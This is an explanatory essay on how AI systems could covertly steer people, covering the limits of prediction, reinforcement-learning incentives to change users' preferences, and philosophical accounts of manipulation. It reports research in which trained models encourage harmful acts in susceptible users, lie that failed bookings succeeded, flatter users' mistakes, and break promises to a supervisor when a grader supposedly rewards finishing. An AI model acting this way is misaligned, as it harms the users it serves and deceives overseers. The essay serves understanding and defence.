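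Small causes can also have large effects, so small errors in a model of someone's state of mind can grow until its forecasts are useless. Where the errors grow exponentially, even a far more capable steerer can predict only a little further ahead. Suppose the errors double every day and the forecasts become useless once the errors have grown a thousandfold. The forecasts are then good for about ten days, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A steerer who measures the starting state a thousand times more precisely gets about ten more days, and one who measures it a million times more precisely gets about twenty more. Nobody knows how fast such errors grow in people.

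Other causes are missing from the data altogether. The retired client's sister may phone on Saturday with a story about an annuity that went wrong, and however clever the adviser is, he cannot deduce the call if he has no evidence of it. He can reduce this problem by asking the client questions or drawing inferences from what she tells him. AISI reports that AI models can infer hidden facts about people, which suggests that not mentioning a fact may not be enough to stop a steerer from working it out.

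All of these limits most constrain a steerer who gets one attempt and must plan far ahead. Regular contact reduces the need for prediction because the steerer can respond to events as they happen, as a driver corrects the car's course after each gust of wind. An adviser can hear about the sister's story on Monday and send something reassuring on Tuesday. Control over the options reduces the need for prediction even further. If all four products in the comparison pay the adviser a commission, he doesn't have to know which one his client will choose.

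### Can the target defy the forecast?

Some philosophers have argued that people are unpredictable in a deeper way. In 1960 the physicist Donald MacKay asked readers to suppose that the brain works like clockwork and that a scientist has calculated what you will choose. If you learn of the forecast and believe it, your brain is no longer in the state the scientist used in the calculation. So even if the forecast is correct for an onlooker, you would not have to accept it as settling what you will do.

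Michael Scriven went further in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965). He imagined a person who wants above all to avoid being predicted, knows the same data and laws of behaviour as the predictor, and can calculate just as well. This person can work out the prediction without being told, then do something else. Scriven concluded that nobody could reliably predict such a person, even if the laws of behaviour were deterministic.

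David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966) that the argument gives both sides enough time to finish their calculations, and that this may be impossible. A simplified version shows the difficulty. Let *P* be the number of steps the predictor can calculate and *A* the number the avoider can. To predict the avoider, the predictor must reproduce all of the avoider's calculations and then take at least one more step. The avoider must do the same to the predictor. So they need:

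*P* ≥ *A* + 1 and *A* ≥ *P* + 1

For any amount of calculation the predictor does, some larger amount would let the avoider escape prediction, and for any amount the avoider does, some larger amount would let the predictor succeed. No pair of amounts lets both succeed, so Scriven's argument does not show that such a person is unpredictable in principle. The argument is also least reassuring where the capability gap is wide, because there the predictor can calculate far more than the target.

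A steerer can avoid the problem by keeping the forecast secret. MacKay's argument applies to a forecast that the person hears, and Scriven's to one that the person can work out. The adviser doesn't tell his client what he expects her to do with the folder, and she can't work it out.

Even if he did tell her his prediction, she could not protect herself by always doing the opposite of what people predict. No forecast he announced would come true, so she would be unpredictable in one sense, but he could sell her the annuity whenever he liked by announcing that she would never buy it.

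### What it costs to be hard to steer

The surest defence is to ignore the steerer's messages, but that also means giving up whatever the steerer knows. Suppose a person must repeatedly choose between two options, one of which is right, and is right 60% of the time alone. An adviser is honest and right with probability 90%. In the other 10% of cases the adviser is dishonest and, in the worst case for her, recommends the wrong option. If her own judgement is independent of the adviser's, then 100 decisions turn out like this:

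| | Her own judgement is right | Her own judgement is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adviser honest and right | 54 | 36 |
| Adviser dishonest and wrong | 6 | 4 |

She and the adviser disagree in 42 cases, and the adviser is right in 36 of them. She should therefore follow the advice even when it contradicts her own view, which makes her right 90% of the time instead of 60%. But if she always follows it, a dishonest adviser who recommends the wrong option gets her to choose it every time. Without advice she would have chosen it 40% of the time, so the dishonest adviser's steering power is 60 percentage points.

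She would be just as steerable if the adviser were only 61% reliable, because she does best to follow anyone more reliable than herself. A wider capability gap makes her more dependent without anyone having to trick her, because the more an honest adviser knows that she doesn't know, the more she loses by refusing advice.

Randomising doesn't remove this trade-off. It can defeat an opponent who exploits habits. In the game where Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary placed the rewards, someone who tossed a coin on every turn would have chosen the target square half the time whatever the adversary did. But a coin is right only 50% of the time when one option is correct. If she instead follows the advice at random, with probability *r*, and otherwise decides alone, then:

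accuracy = 60% + 30*r*

dishonest adviser's steering power = 60*r*

Both terms in *r* are in percentage points. She loses half a point of accuracy for each point of steering power she takes away from a dishonest adviser.

Committing in advance works better when some mistakes are much worse than others. Following the adviser corrects 36 of her mistakes and adds six new ones, so it is worthwhile unless the mistakes caused by his dishonesty are more than six times as harmful as ordinary ones. She could therefore decide to take advice freely on small or reversible choices, but to put no more than a third of her savings into any one product, whoever recommends it. She has to set that rule before the adviser starts influencing her and keep to it even when he offers a good argument for an exception.

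Hearing a rival can improve both accuracy and safety. Suppose a second adviser is equally reliable and completely independent of the first. She follows them when they agree and uses her own judgement when they don't. They are both right in 81% of cases and disagree in 18%, so her accuracy is:

0.81 + 0.18 × 0.60 = 92%

When a dishonest adviser faces an honest rival, the person they advise chooses the wrong option only 40% of the time, as often as she would with no advice.

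Some evidence suggests that later correction works in practice. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had language models discuss conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. Models that argued for a theory substantially raised people's belief in it, but later corrections reversed the effect. In ordinary life, people may never receive a correction, particularly if they don't know they have been misled.

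The calculation also depends on the two advisers being independent. If they share a hidden aim, they will agree in the dishonest cases too, and her accuracy will fall back to 90%. Two AI advisers built on the same model may not be independent, even if different companies offer them. An analyst in the farming trial who asked an ordinary version of the coding agent for a second opinion would usually have received the same opinion again.

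## How training gives AI systems a reason to influence people

In most of the experiments on covert steering, a researcher wrote the hidden aim into the AI system's instructions. Training can produce a similar aim without anyone choosing it. Developers often use reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out behaviour, receives a numerical reward and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high one. If the reward comes from people's clicks, ratings or approval, the system can raise it by doing what people want or by changing people so that they approve of what it does. Training reinforces both because it depends only on the reward. Similarly, a financial adviser whose bonus depends on a satisfaction survey can raise it by giving his client better advice or by persuading her to expect less.

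### A model in which preferences can change

Researchers usually describe reinforcement learning as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of situations, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one situation to another, and a reward function that scores every step. The reward function is fixed, but a person's preferences can change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses a family of reward functions, one for each cognitive state the person could be in. The cognitive state θ includes preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the person rates the system's actions. An action can change θ as well as the outside world, so the system can affect the standard by which the person judges it.

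Their definitions compare the system with an inactive policy, under which it always does nothing. The natural reward evolution is the way the person's reward function would develop under that policy, expressed as a probability for each possible sequence of cognitive states. A policy influences the person if it changes those probabilities:

P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … given the policy) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … given inaction)

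An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that maximises it influences the person in this sense. There is no incentive if even one of the best policies leaves the natural evolution unchanged. The definition applies whether the change is good or bad, so an app that teaches children to love reading or to gamble influences them in either case.

Their main example is a user called Bob. At each step, a recommender system can show him conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his ordinary self. He rates the two actions differently in each state:

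| | Show conspiracy theories | Do nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary Bob | −100 | 10 |
| Conspiracy-theorist Bob | 100 | −100 |

Suppose Bob starts as his ordinary self and the system maximises the sum of the ratings he gives at each moment. Converting him costs 110 points in the first step, because he gives −100 instead of 10. In every later step he gives 100 instead of 10, a gain of 90. Over *H* steps, converting him pays if:

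90(*H* − 1) > 110

A system that plans at least three steps ahead will do what Bob strongly objects to, because doing so changes him into someone who is easier to please.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases where a person has two possible reward functions and can change from one to the other but not back. If the person's long-run average rating can be higher after the change than without it, a system that maximises these ratings has an influence incentive once it plans far enough ahead. A one-off penalty cannot prevent this, because later gains eventually outweigh it.

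Making the system short-sighted would protect Bob but could harm other users. Clickbait gets a high rating now but makes people distrust the recommendations later. A system that plans only one step ahead will keep recommending it, while one that plans further ahead may stop because the later low ratings count against it. YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

### Whose preferences should count

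The best policy for Bob depends on which version of him does the rating. Over three steps, starting from ordinary Bob, the totals are:

| Whose ratings count | Never show conspiracy theories | Always show them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bob at the start | 30 | −300 |
| Bob at each moment | 30 | 100 |
| Bob at the end | 30 | 300 |

Recommender systems that learn from clicks come closest to using Bob's ratings at each moment. Using his ratings at the end is even worse for ordinary Bob, because his objections are then ignored and converting him raises the system's reward even if there is only one step. Carroll and colleagues argue that the usual way of training chatbots, reinforcement learning from human feedback, resembles using ratings at the end. People compare answers after reading them, when an answer may already have flattered or misled them. The match is only approximate, since real training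 differs from the model in many ways.

A system trained to satisfy the preferences Bob had at the start has a reason to keep them from changing, even though using those preferences seems safest. A developer can approximate this approach by learning a user's preferences once and then training the system to satisfy them. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns what he likes, it will keep him that way, and if he loses interest it will draw him back. Retraining may not help, since Bob will still ask for the same things. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) makes a similar criticism of personalised assistants, which aim at the preferences they currently infer and so fail to allow for change.

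This objective can also lead a system to change the preferences it is supposed to serve. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate being one. A system that optimises for his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, although he now rates every step at −10.

Carroll and colleagues give Diana, who is lying tired on the couch with her phone, the same ratings as Bob. She doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise, but once she is energised she is glad of the nudges. Many people would want the system to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but any rule that uses only the ratings must treat them alike. Both approve afterwards, so later approval is a doubtful test of consent. A critic could reply that the model leaves out what makes the cases different, such as how each change happens. Carroll and colleagues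 concede that the description is incomplete, but doubt that anyone could record everything relevant in practice.

### Influence compared with what?

These definitions, like the measure of steering power, need a baseline, and a recommender system has no obvious one because every feed shows something. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction because a system based on upvotes would probably do that by default. They admit this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

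The choice of baseline can determine whether there is any influence to report. Suppose that 5% of people would develop a taste for conspiracy videos within a year if they had no feed, and 12% would with either a chronological feed or a company's recommender system. The recommender system then raises the share by seven percentage points compared with no feed, but does not change it compared with a chronological feed.

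The person as she is today is no better a baseline. Carroll and colleagues noted in 2023 that people change without being manipulated, and that many changes are good, as when a news feed keeps someone informed. The natural course of events may also be bad for her, so a system that preserves it could let an addiction keep growing.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, doubt that a neutral baseline exists. They argue that people form preferences partly through the tools they use, and that even asking someone what she prefers helps shape her answer. They want developers to govern how preferences develop, for instance by favouring changes that people endorse on reflection and that rest on good information. This view is more realistic than treating a person's preferences as a fixed reward function, but someone still has to decide which changes meet the standard.

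### From an incentive to an intention

A system with an influence incentive does not necessarily manipulate anyone. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll and colleagues separate four aspects of manipulation, each of which is hard to establish:

| Aspect | Question | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incentives | Would influencing people raise the system's reward? | The answer depends on the whole training process, not just the stated objective |
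| Intent | Does the system plan its behaviour around that influence? | Its expectations and goals are hard to read from its internal workings |
| Covertness | Are people unaware of how it is trying to change them? | People can be mistaken, and asking them may prompt a yes |
| Harm | Are people worse off than they would otherwise have been? | The answer depends on the baseline |

A system may fail to act on an incentive because it had too little data or training. A language model can also acquire manipulative habits by imitating internet text, without any reward for influencing people. Paternalistic nudges can exploit people's inertia and still benefit them.

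Intent is the strangest of the four to ascribe to software, and philosophers disagree about whether even human manipulation requires it. Carroll and colleagues treat a system as intending to do something if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how doing so affects some objective, whether or not it is conscious. They review several tests for this. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner count an action as intended if the system took it, had alternatives, and expected none of them to serve its objective better. Ashton also requires the system to foresee the result, be able to observe it, and benefit from it.

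Both tests require knowing what the system expects, which is hard to extract from a language model. Kenton and colleagues suggest asking instead whether the system would behave differently if its actions had different effects. If a chatbot flatters people while flattery raises its ratings, and becomes blunt when bluntness raises them, we have good reason to treat the flattery as a means to higher ratings.

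### Models that learned whom to mislead

An early demonstration that these incentives can corrupt a language model came from Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already gone through safety training, and repeatedly retrained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users. Within a few rounds of training, the model learned harmful behaviour in four settings:

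- As a therapist, it encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence.
- When a booking tool failed, it told users that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk them out of the trip.
- When users were unsure about trying something harmful, it left out the risks. Users who went ahead enjoyed themselves and rated its later messages more highly.
- When users asked about politics, it agreed strongly with even extreme views.

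The third setting is closest to Bob's case because the model raised its ratings by changing what users did and how they felt. In the therapy and political conversations, it mostly told people what they wanted to hear.

In a further experiment, only 2% of the therapy users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their background information and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else suitable advice. Training favours this behaviour because it earns the most reward. Suppose each user gives 1 point for the kind of response they like and −1 for the other kind. Giving everyone good advice earns an average of 0.96 points, giving everyone harmful encouragement earns −0.96, and giving each group what it likes earns 1. The extra 0.04 points over good advice come entirely from the most vulnerable users.

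Standard tests can also miss harm to a small share of users. When 2% of users were susceptible, the model scored no worse on tests of sycophancy and toxicity than it had before the training. Adding safety data, up to 75% of the training material, improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Using another AI model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In the booking task, though, the model trained with the filter stopped lying and instead learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

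Williams and colleagues also let the model write its reasoning where users could not see it. The model almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and quite often expressed a willingness to manipulate the user for that purpose. Williams and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about the model's intent from this, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

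The experiments are good evidence that user feedback can teach targeted manipulation, but they don't show how often commercial chatbots learn it. The users were simulated, and the models are old and small by current standards. Training covered only one or two exchanges, and attempts with up to ten were too unstable to produce more harm.

### Sycophancy in newer models

Research since then has focused on sycophancy, a tendency to affirm what users believe even when they are wrong. Although the model follows the user, its agreement changes what she believes if she would otherwise have noticed her mistake.

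Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show how training on human preferences can increase it. Developers first train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the chatbot to score highly on it. In the simplest case, every answer that agrees with a user's mistake gets one score and every answer that corrects it gets another. Training then changes the odds of agreement as follows:

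odds after training = odds before × *e*^(β × reward gap)

The reward gap is the score for agreeing minus the score for correcting, and β measures how strongly training optimizes for reward. Suppose a model agrees with a mistake 20% of the time before training, and the gap is 1. Training raises agreement to about 40% if β is 1 and to about 65% if β is 2. A model that is nearly certain of the right answer and agrees only 1% of the time would reach only about 3% with β at 1, so training amplifies an existing tendency much more easily than it creates one.

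Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on questions that included a user's mistake. For roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, answers that agreed with the mistake scored higher on average than those that didn't. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers made a chatbot more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the others. Training on such rewards can therefore make a model more honest where they favour correction.

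It is less clear that people generally prefer flattery. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three collections of human judgements. In one that Anthropic collected from paid crowdworkers, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one in 35.5% of comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in public votes on Chatbot Arena and 1.5 points in a collection from five countries. It was often largest where the user was right and agreement was warranted. For moral claims that were wrong, the gap was 23.4 points in the public votes and −2.3 points in the five-country collection, so how much the data favours agreement depends heavily on the developer's choice of raters and instructions.

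These findings are compatible with those of Shapira and colleagues, because a weak preference concentrated in certain questions can still grow under training. Feedback may not be the only source of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reports conflicting evidence on whether models are already sycophantic before training on feedback.

A model can also become more sycophantic after training ends. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, across 14 models, placing a profile of the user directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. In the large British experiments on political issues, personal information added little to persuasion, so it may do more to make a model give in to users than to help the model persuade them.

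### Models that aim to please their grader

In all these cases, a model could have learned separate habits that happen to earn approval, such as agreeing or reassuring, or it could have learned to work out what its grader rewards and do that. The second kind of model would have a general reason to influence whoever grades it, including in situations unlike its training.

The two are hard to tell apart because they behave identically as long as the grader rewards the right thing. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated them by changing what models believed about the grader. The study used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of reinforcement learning, without safety training. One copy of each version read thousands of invented documents saying that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership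 wanted honesty. Another copy read documents saying the reverse.

Each copy then promised a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool and faced a coding task it could complete only by breaking the promise.

| | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early version | 40% | 24% |
| Late version | 87% | 9% |

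The difference grew from 16 percentage points to 78. This comparison is close to the behavioural test Kenton and colleagues proposed, and the result suggests that the late version was honest largely when it expected honesty to be rewarded. On tests of coding style, later versions also sided more with the grader against users, but the increase was clear in only two of the four main tests. The graders were automated, and Højmark and colleagues did not test whether a model would try to influence a human grader. Their results show that training can produce the motive, but not whether models would act on it by manipulating people.

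### What the remedies cost

The narrowest remedy is to penalise agreement with mistakes. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing this agreement. In the example above, that penalty is 1 point. It cancels the reward gap and brings agreement back down from 40% to 20%, which would leave the model as sycophantic as it was before the training. The developer also needs a reliable way to detect agreement, which is difficult when a model agrees through what it emphasises or leaves out. A model under training may also learn to exploit the detector's errors.

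*MONA* (2025) proposes another approach, which is to train a system only on the reward for its next action and to include in that reward an overseer's judgement of how good the action is for the long run. Bob's later enthusiasm would not add to the reward, so the system would have no reason to convert him unless the overseer approved. The drawback is that the system cannot learn from later results that a plan works better than the overseer expected. Rewarding only the next action would not, by itself, have protected the therapy users in the experiments by Williams and colleagues, because the model received its thumbs-up for a single reply.

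A developer can also change the objective so that the system gets no reward for effects that come from changing a person's preferences. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) gives the example of an agent that can either take a long path or push someone off a short path into a river. With the modified objective, the agent calculates its reward as if the person were still on the short path, so it gains nothing by pushing them and goes the long way. If it knocks the person off by accident, it can still take the short path afterwards.

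Such an objective would score every step by the preferences Bob would have had without the system, so showing him conspiracy theories would earn −100 each time. But the developer has to decide which parts of a person to protect and estimate how those parts would have developed without the system. A therapy chatbot would get no credit for helping a patient to want better things. Derek would still end up a miserable poet, because only his original ambition would count.

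A stricter rule forbids any departure from the natural reward evolution. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, it allows the system only to do nothing. They also propose a rule that permits influence if every version of the person, before or after any possible change, rates the system's policy at least as highly as inaction. This rule would allow a tutor whom the pupil welcomes both before and after learning. But ordinary Bob objects to the conspiracy theories and tired Diana objects to the nudges, so the system must do nothing in either case. Where the rule permits nothing useful, Carroll and colleagues suggest asking whether anyone should build the system.

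## When unnoticed influence is manipulation and when it is compulsion

An influence incentive can lead to good or bad changes in people, so we can't tell from the incentive alone whether anyone has been wronged. To judge that, we need to know what manipulation is and what is wrong with it. Philosophers disagree about both, and their answers are easiest to compare when applied to the same case.

Suppose the adviser has prepared two folders of equal length for his client, and everything in both is true. He predicts that she will buy the annuity if she reads the first and keep her savings in an investment fund if she reads the second. He gives her the first because he wants the sale, and she buys the annuity.

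The adviser could say in his defence that he had to give her something and that no folder can contain every relevant fact, but he did not have to select the facts for this purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defence of nudges with the example of a man on a subway car so crowded that passengers can't help bumping into each other. He uses the crush to bump a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes. Some bumping was unavoidable, but that doesn't excuse him for bumping his rival on purpose.

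### Hidden influence and trickery

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decision by exploiting a weakness in how she decides. People can take persuasion or threats into account when they decide if they know about them, but they can't do this with influence they don't notice, and they feel played if they find out later.

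On this view, the adviser manipulates his client if she could not easily have discovered how he chose the pages and if he exploited a weakness, such as her reading habits. The prosecutor in the economists' courtroom example met neither condition, since the judge knew how he had designed his test and reasoned correctly. A steerer can therefore have great power over someone without manipulating her.

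The main objection is that some manipulation is obvious. *(Online) manipulation* (Klenk, 2021) discusses a case in which Adams and Wilson are competing for a promotion. Wilson is a recovering alcoholic. Adams drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and describes the pleasures of drunkenness, all without hiding that he wants her to relapse. She relapses, and he gets the promotion. Susser and colleagues suspect that in most such cases the manipulator tried to hide his strategy and failed, but Adams did not try to hide his.

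Klenk also objects that this view makes manipulation depend on how alert the victim is. If the client finds out how the adviser chose the pages and buys the annuity anyway, then on this view he has not manipulated her, even though he acted just as he would have if she had noticed nothing. Klenk worries that governments that accepted this view would teach the public to spot manipulation instead of restraining the manipulators.

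Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, defines manipulation by the manipulator's intent. He compares a person's beliefs, desires and emotions to levers, each with an ideal setting. Ideally, people attend to beliefs that are true and relevant, want what they think they have reason to want, and feel emotions that fit the situation. A manipulator tries to move a lever away from the setting he thinks is ideal for the other person. One way is to deliberately leave out relevant information, as when charity fundraisers don't mention that most donations go to overheads such as their own large salaries. The adviser therefore manipulates his client if he thinks something in the second folder matters to her decision and withholds it to make the sale.

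This account explains why the same technique can be manipulative in one case and not in another. A speaker who vividly describes starving children to make a listener feel the sadness that the speaker thinks their suffering deserves is using moral persuasion, but one who stirs up anger that he thinks is unwarranted is manipulating. Under Noggle's definition, manipulation is also like lying in that it depends on what the speaker believes, not on what is true.

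But people with terrible standards then don't count as manipulators if they are sincere. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, imagines a man, Egon, who believes that other people's minds are in their ideal state whenever they serve his interests. Whatever Egon does to get his way, he is moving people towards what he considers ideal, so on Noggle's account he never manipulates anyone. Likewise, an adviser who had convinced himself that clients need to know only what would persuade them to buy annuities would not count as manipulating them.

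In *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, Barnhill accepts the core of Noggle's account but thinks it counts too many cases as manipulation. She compares two imaginary aides to a president. One tells him that a tough-looking policy will get him re-elected, which may make him act more selfishly than he should but is not manipulation. The other manipulates him by flattering his image of himself as a cowboy. Barnhill therefore adds that the victim must fall short of the ideal in a way that is typically against her own interests, or is likely to be in the circumstances. People who choose retirement products on one-sided information typically do worse for it, so the adviser would probably still count as a manipulator even if the annuity turned out to suit this client.

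Barnhill also contrasts a homeowner who bakes cookies before a viewing to make the house smell good with a bakery that puts fresh cookies in an open window. Only the homeowner manipulates people. One explanation is that the smell is evidence about the cookies but not about the house. By that standard, the newspaper feature about people who outlived their savings is more like the bakery's cookies, since an annuity protects people against outliving their savings. If the adviser did something wrong, he did it by leaving information out.

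Robert Goodin proposed an older test, which Noggle describes in his survey of political manipulation. An influence is manipulative, on this test, if it is deceptive and contrary to the person's "putative will", meaning what she would have decided without it. The test fails for the second folder because the client would have chosen the annuity after one selection of true information and the fund after another, so it is unclear which choice represents her will.

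### Good reasons chosen for their effect

The client may have bought the annuity for good reasons. In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, Gorin (2014) argues that this doesn't rule out manipulation. In one of his examples, a man plans to tell someone an outrageous lie in two months. To win her trust, he gives her sensible advice, sound arguments and facts she can easily check. He then has to leave the country before he can tell the lie. She heard only the truth from him and had good reason to trust him, but if she later read his diary, she could reasonably conclude that he had been manipulating her for two months.

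Gorin's other main example is a presidential candidate who cares only about global warming and knows she can't win on that issue. She adopts whatever other policies are popular, argues for them persuasively and wins. Gorin thinks the candidate has manipulated the voters even if those policies were the right ones. The philosopher Claudia Mills had described manipulators as people who choose reasons for their effect on people, so a bad reason can work as well as a good one. Gorin points out that such a manipulator will also use good reasons whenever they are more effective.

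In later work quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gorin described manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. One way to apply this to the adviser is to ask whether he would have handed over the other folder if the facts had favoured the fund. If he would still have given her the first folder, he based his choice on her likely reaction rather than on the merits of the products.

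Massimo Renzo's account, also described in the encyclopedia, requires more. He argues that a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she does the wrong thing or does the right thing for the wrong reason. But it is hard to say which reasons count. The client responded well to the reasons in her folder, but not to all the reasons that existed. If the annuity and the fund are about equally good for her, she had enough reason to choose either, so it is hard to say how she failed to respond to her reasons. The same difficulty arises with the 50 analysts whose AI coding agent had a hidden lean, because both options in each of their decisions were defensible.

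Klenk avoids this difficulty by looking only at how the influencer chose his method. On his account, someone manipulates another person if he wants her to do something and doesn't care whether his method shows her the reasons she has to do it. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* gives the example of a politician who wins an election with good arguments for protecting the environment, though she does not care about it at all. The adviser can care only about his commission and still not be a manipulator, as long as he would have chosen different pages if these had not shown the client her reasons. He manipulated her if he would have used an irrelevant or misleading folder that worked just as well.

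This test classifies many people as manipulative, including defence lawyers, who choose the arguments most likely to sway the jury, and parents, who get small children dressed by whatever means work. Klenk accepts that parents and lovers often manipulate and thinks this is often permissible. If so, calling the adviser manipulative does not imply that he did anything wrong, and a further argument is needed to show that he did.

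Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King take another approach in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), placing some manipulation between rational persuasion and coercion. They describe a patient who takes a drug because his doctor will be upset if he refuses. The doctor has not convinced him, and refusing would be awkward but not overwhelmingly difficult. Their approach explains why nagging and sulking seem manipulative even when everyone can see what is going on.

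The folder puts no such pressure on the client, although the adviser could add some by looking hurt when she hesitates. He may still be manipulating her, since few philosophers think all manipulation works by pressure. Iago, for example, relies on lies and insinuation. Faden and Beauchamp also count influence as psychological manipulation when it works through mental processes other than understanding. Barnhill objects that by this definition, flirtatiously asking someone on a date would be manipulative.

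### Where the accounts disagree

The accounts give different answers when the details of the case change. Consider three versions of it:

- **Secret:** the adviser leaves out facts that he thinks the client needs, and she can't easily tell.
- **Well-meant:** he thinks the annuity is best for her and that the first folder tells her all she needs to know, but he chose it only because it would work. She doesn't know how he chose it.
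- **Announced:** he leaves out facts that he thinks she needs, but tells her that he chose the pages to sell her an annuity.

None of these philosophers discusses the two folders, so the answers below are inferences from their definitions.

| Does he manipulate her? | Secret | Well-meant | Announced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Yes, if he exploits a weakness | Yes, if he exploits a weakness | No |
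| Trickery (Noggle) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Failure to track reasons (Gorin) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Interference with responding to reasons (Renzo) | Yes, if she falls short | No | Yes, if she falls short |
| Carelessness about reasons (Klenk) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pressure (Faden, Beauchamp and King) | No | No | No |

For Susser and colleagues, whether the adviser manipulates the client depends on what she can notice. For Noggle and Renzo it depends on where he is trying to lead her, and for Gorin and Klenk on why he chose his method. Disclosure therefore settles whether he is manipulating her only if manipulation is defined as hidden influence. Disclosure may also do little to reduce his power to steer her, as the open conversation about basic income suggests.

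Some philosophers doubt that any definition will work. Shlomo Cohen, whose view the encyclopedia summarises, thinks that an influence can be more or less manipulative depending on how many typical features it has, such as exploiting vulnerabilities or lacking transparency, and that no set of them is decisive. Barnhill has suggested elsewhere that identifying which feature of an influence people object to often matters more in practice than agreeing on a definition. The client could complain that the adviser hid how he chose the pages, that he kept facts from her, or that he didn't care whether she understood. Each complaint calls for a different remedy.

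### Does manipulation need intent?

According to Noggle, nobody can manipulate by accident, because manipulation is an attempt to lead someone astray. Kate Manne offers a possible counterexample in Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who pay her too little attention. The presents seem designed to make them feel guilty, but Joan does not consciously intend this. Marcia Baron argues that people manipulate if they aim to get their way and are reckless about how they do it.

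The question becomes pressing if the adviser hands the job to software that tries thousands of folders and keeps the ones that lead to sales. We may be able to use Carroll and colleagues' tests to find out whether the software has something like a plan, but it need not have any view about what the client ought to read. One could conclude that the software can't manipulate her, that manipulation doesn't require intent, or that software manipulates only in a loose sense.

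Carelessness is a failing only in an agent that could have taken care, so Klenk's account fits software less well than it seems to. The program selects folders without any concern for whether they show people their reasons, but a thermostat lacks that concern too. A more promising option, which the encyclopedia also mentions, is to look at the people responsible for the software. An adviser who uses a program that he knows selects only for sales has himself been careless, whether or not the program has anything like a mind.

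### What is wrong with it

Few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong, all things considered. An interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is hidden seems to do the right thing. A common view is that manipulation is wrong unless something outweighs or cancels the objection to it. Saving lives may outweigh the objection, and in games that involve trickery the objection may not apply at all.

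Harm can't be the only thing wrong with manipulation, though it is the simplest objection and makes manipulation worse. Even if the annuity suits the client perfectly, she could still reasonably resent the way the adviser sold it to her.

A second objection is that manipulation undermines autonomy, a person's ability to run her own life. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2018), in *Online Manipulation*, argue that it does so by subverting her power to make decisions. Sarah Buss disagrees, pointing out that manipulators usually rely on their victims to make a choice, and that autonomous people may welcome some manipulation, for example in courtship. One reply is that one-sided information leaves the client free to choose but makes it harder for her to achieve the aims she set for herself.

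Klenk and Hancock (2019) add that only empirical research can show whether manipulative technology reduces people's autonomy. The experiments with magicians' forces showed that researchers could not simply ask people how free they felt.

*Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) argues instead from welfare that manipulators replace the choices of the people whose lives are at stake, who probably know more about those lives, with the choices of outsiders who probably lack important information. This argument gets weaker as the capability gap widens. After fifteen years the adviser knows a great deal about his client, and a steerer who knew better than she did what would make her happy could use the same argument to justify steering her. He would still need a reason to use that knowledge for her benefit rather than his own.

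The remaining objection to manipulation is that manipulators treat people as things to operate. It seems odd to apply this to the adviser, who gave his client true information and left her to think about it for a weekend, since nobody reasons with a machine. Renzo replies that involving her reasoning makes the treatment worse, because the adviser used her own ability to reason as a means to his ends. Even an adviser who wanted only what was best for her would be imposing his own decision about which goal she should pursue and how.

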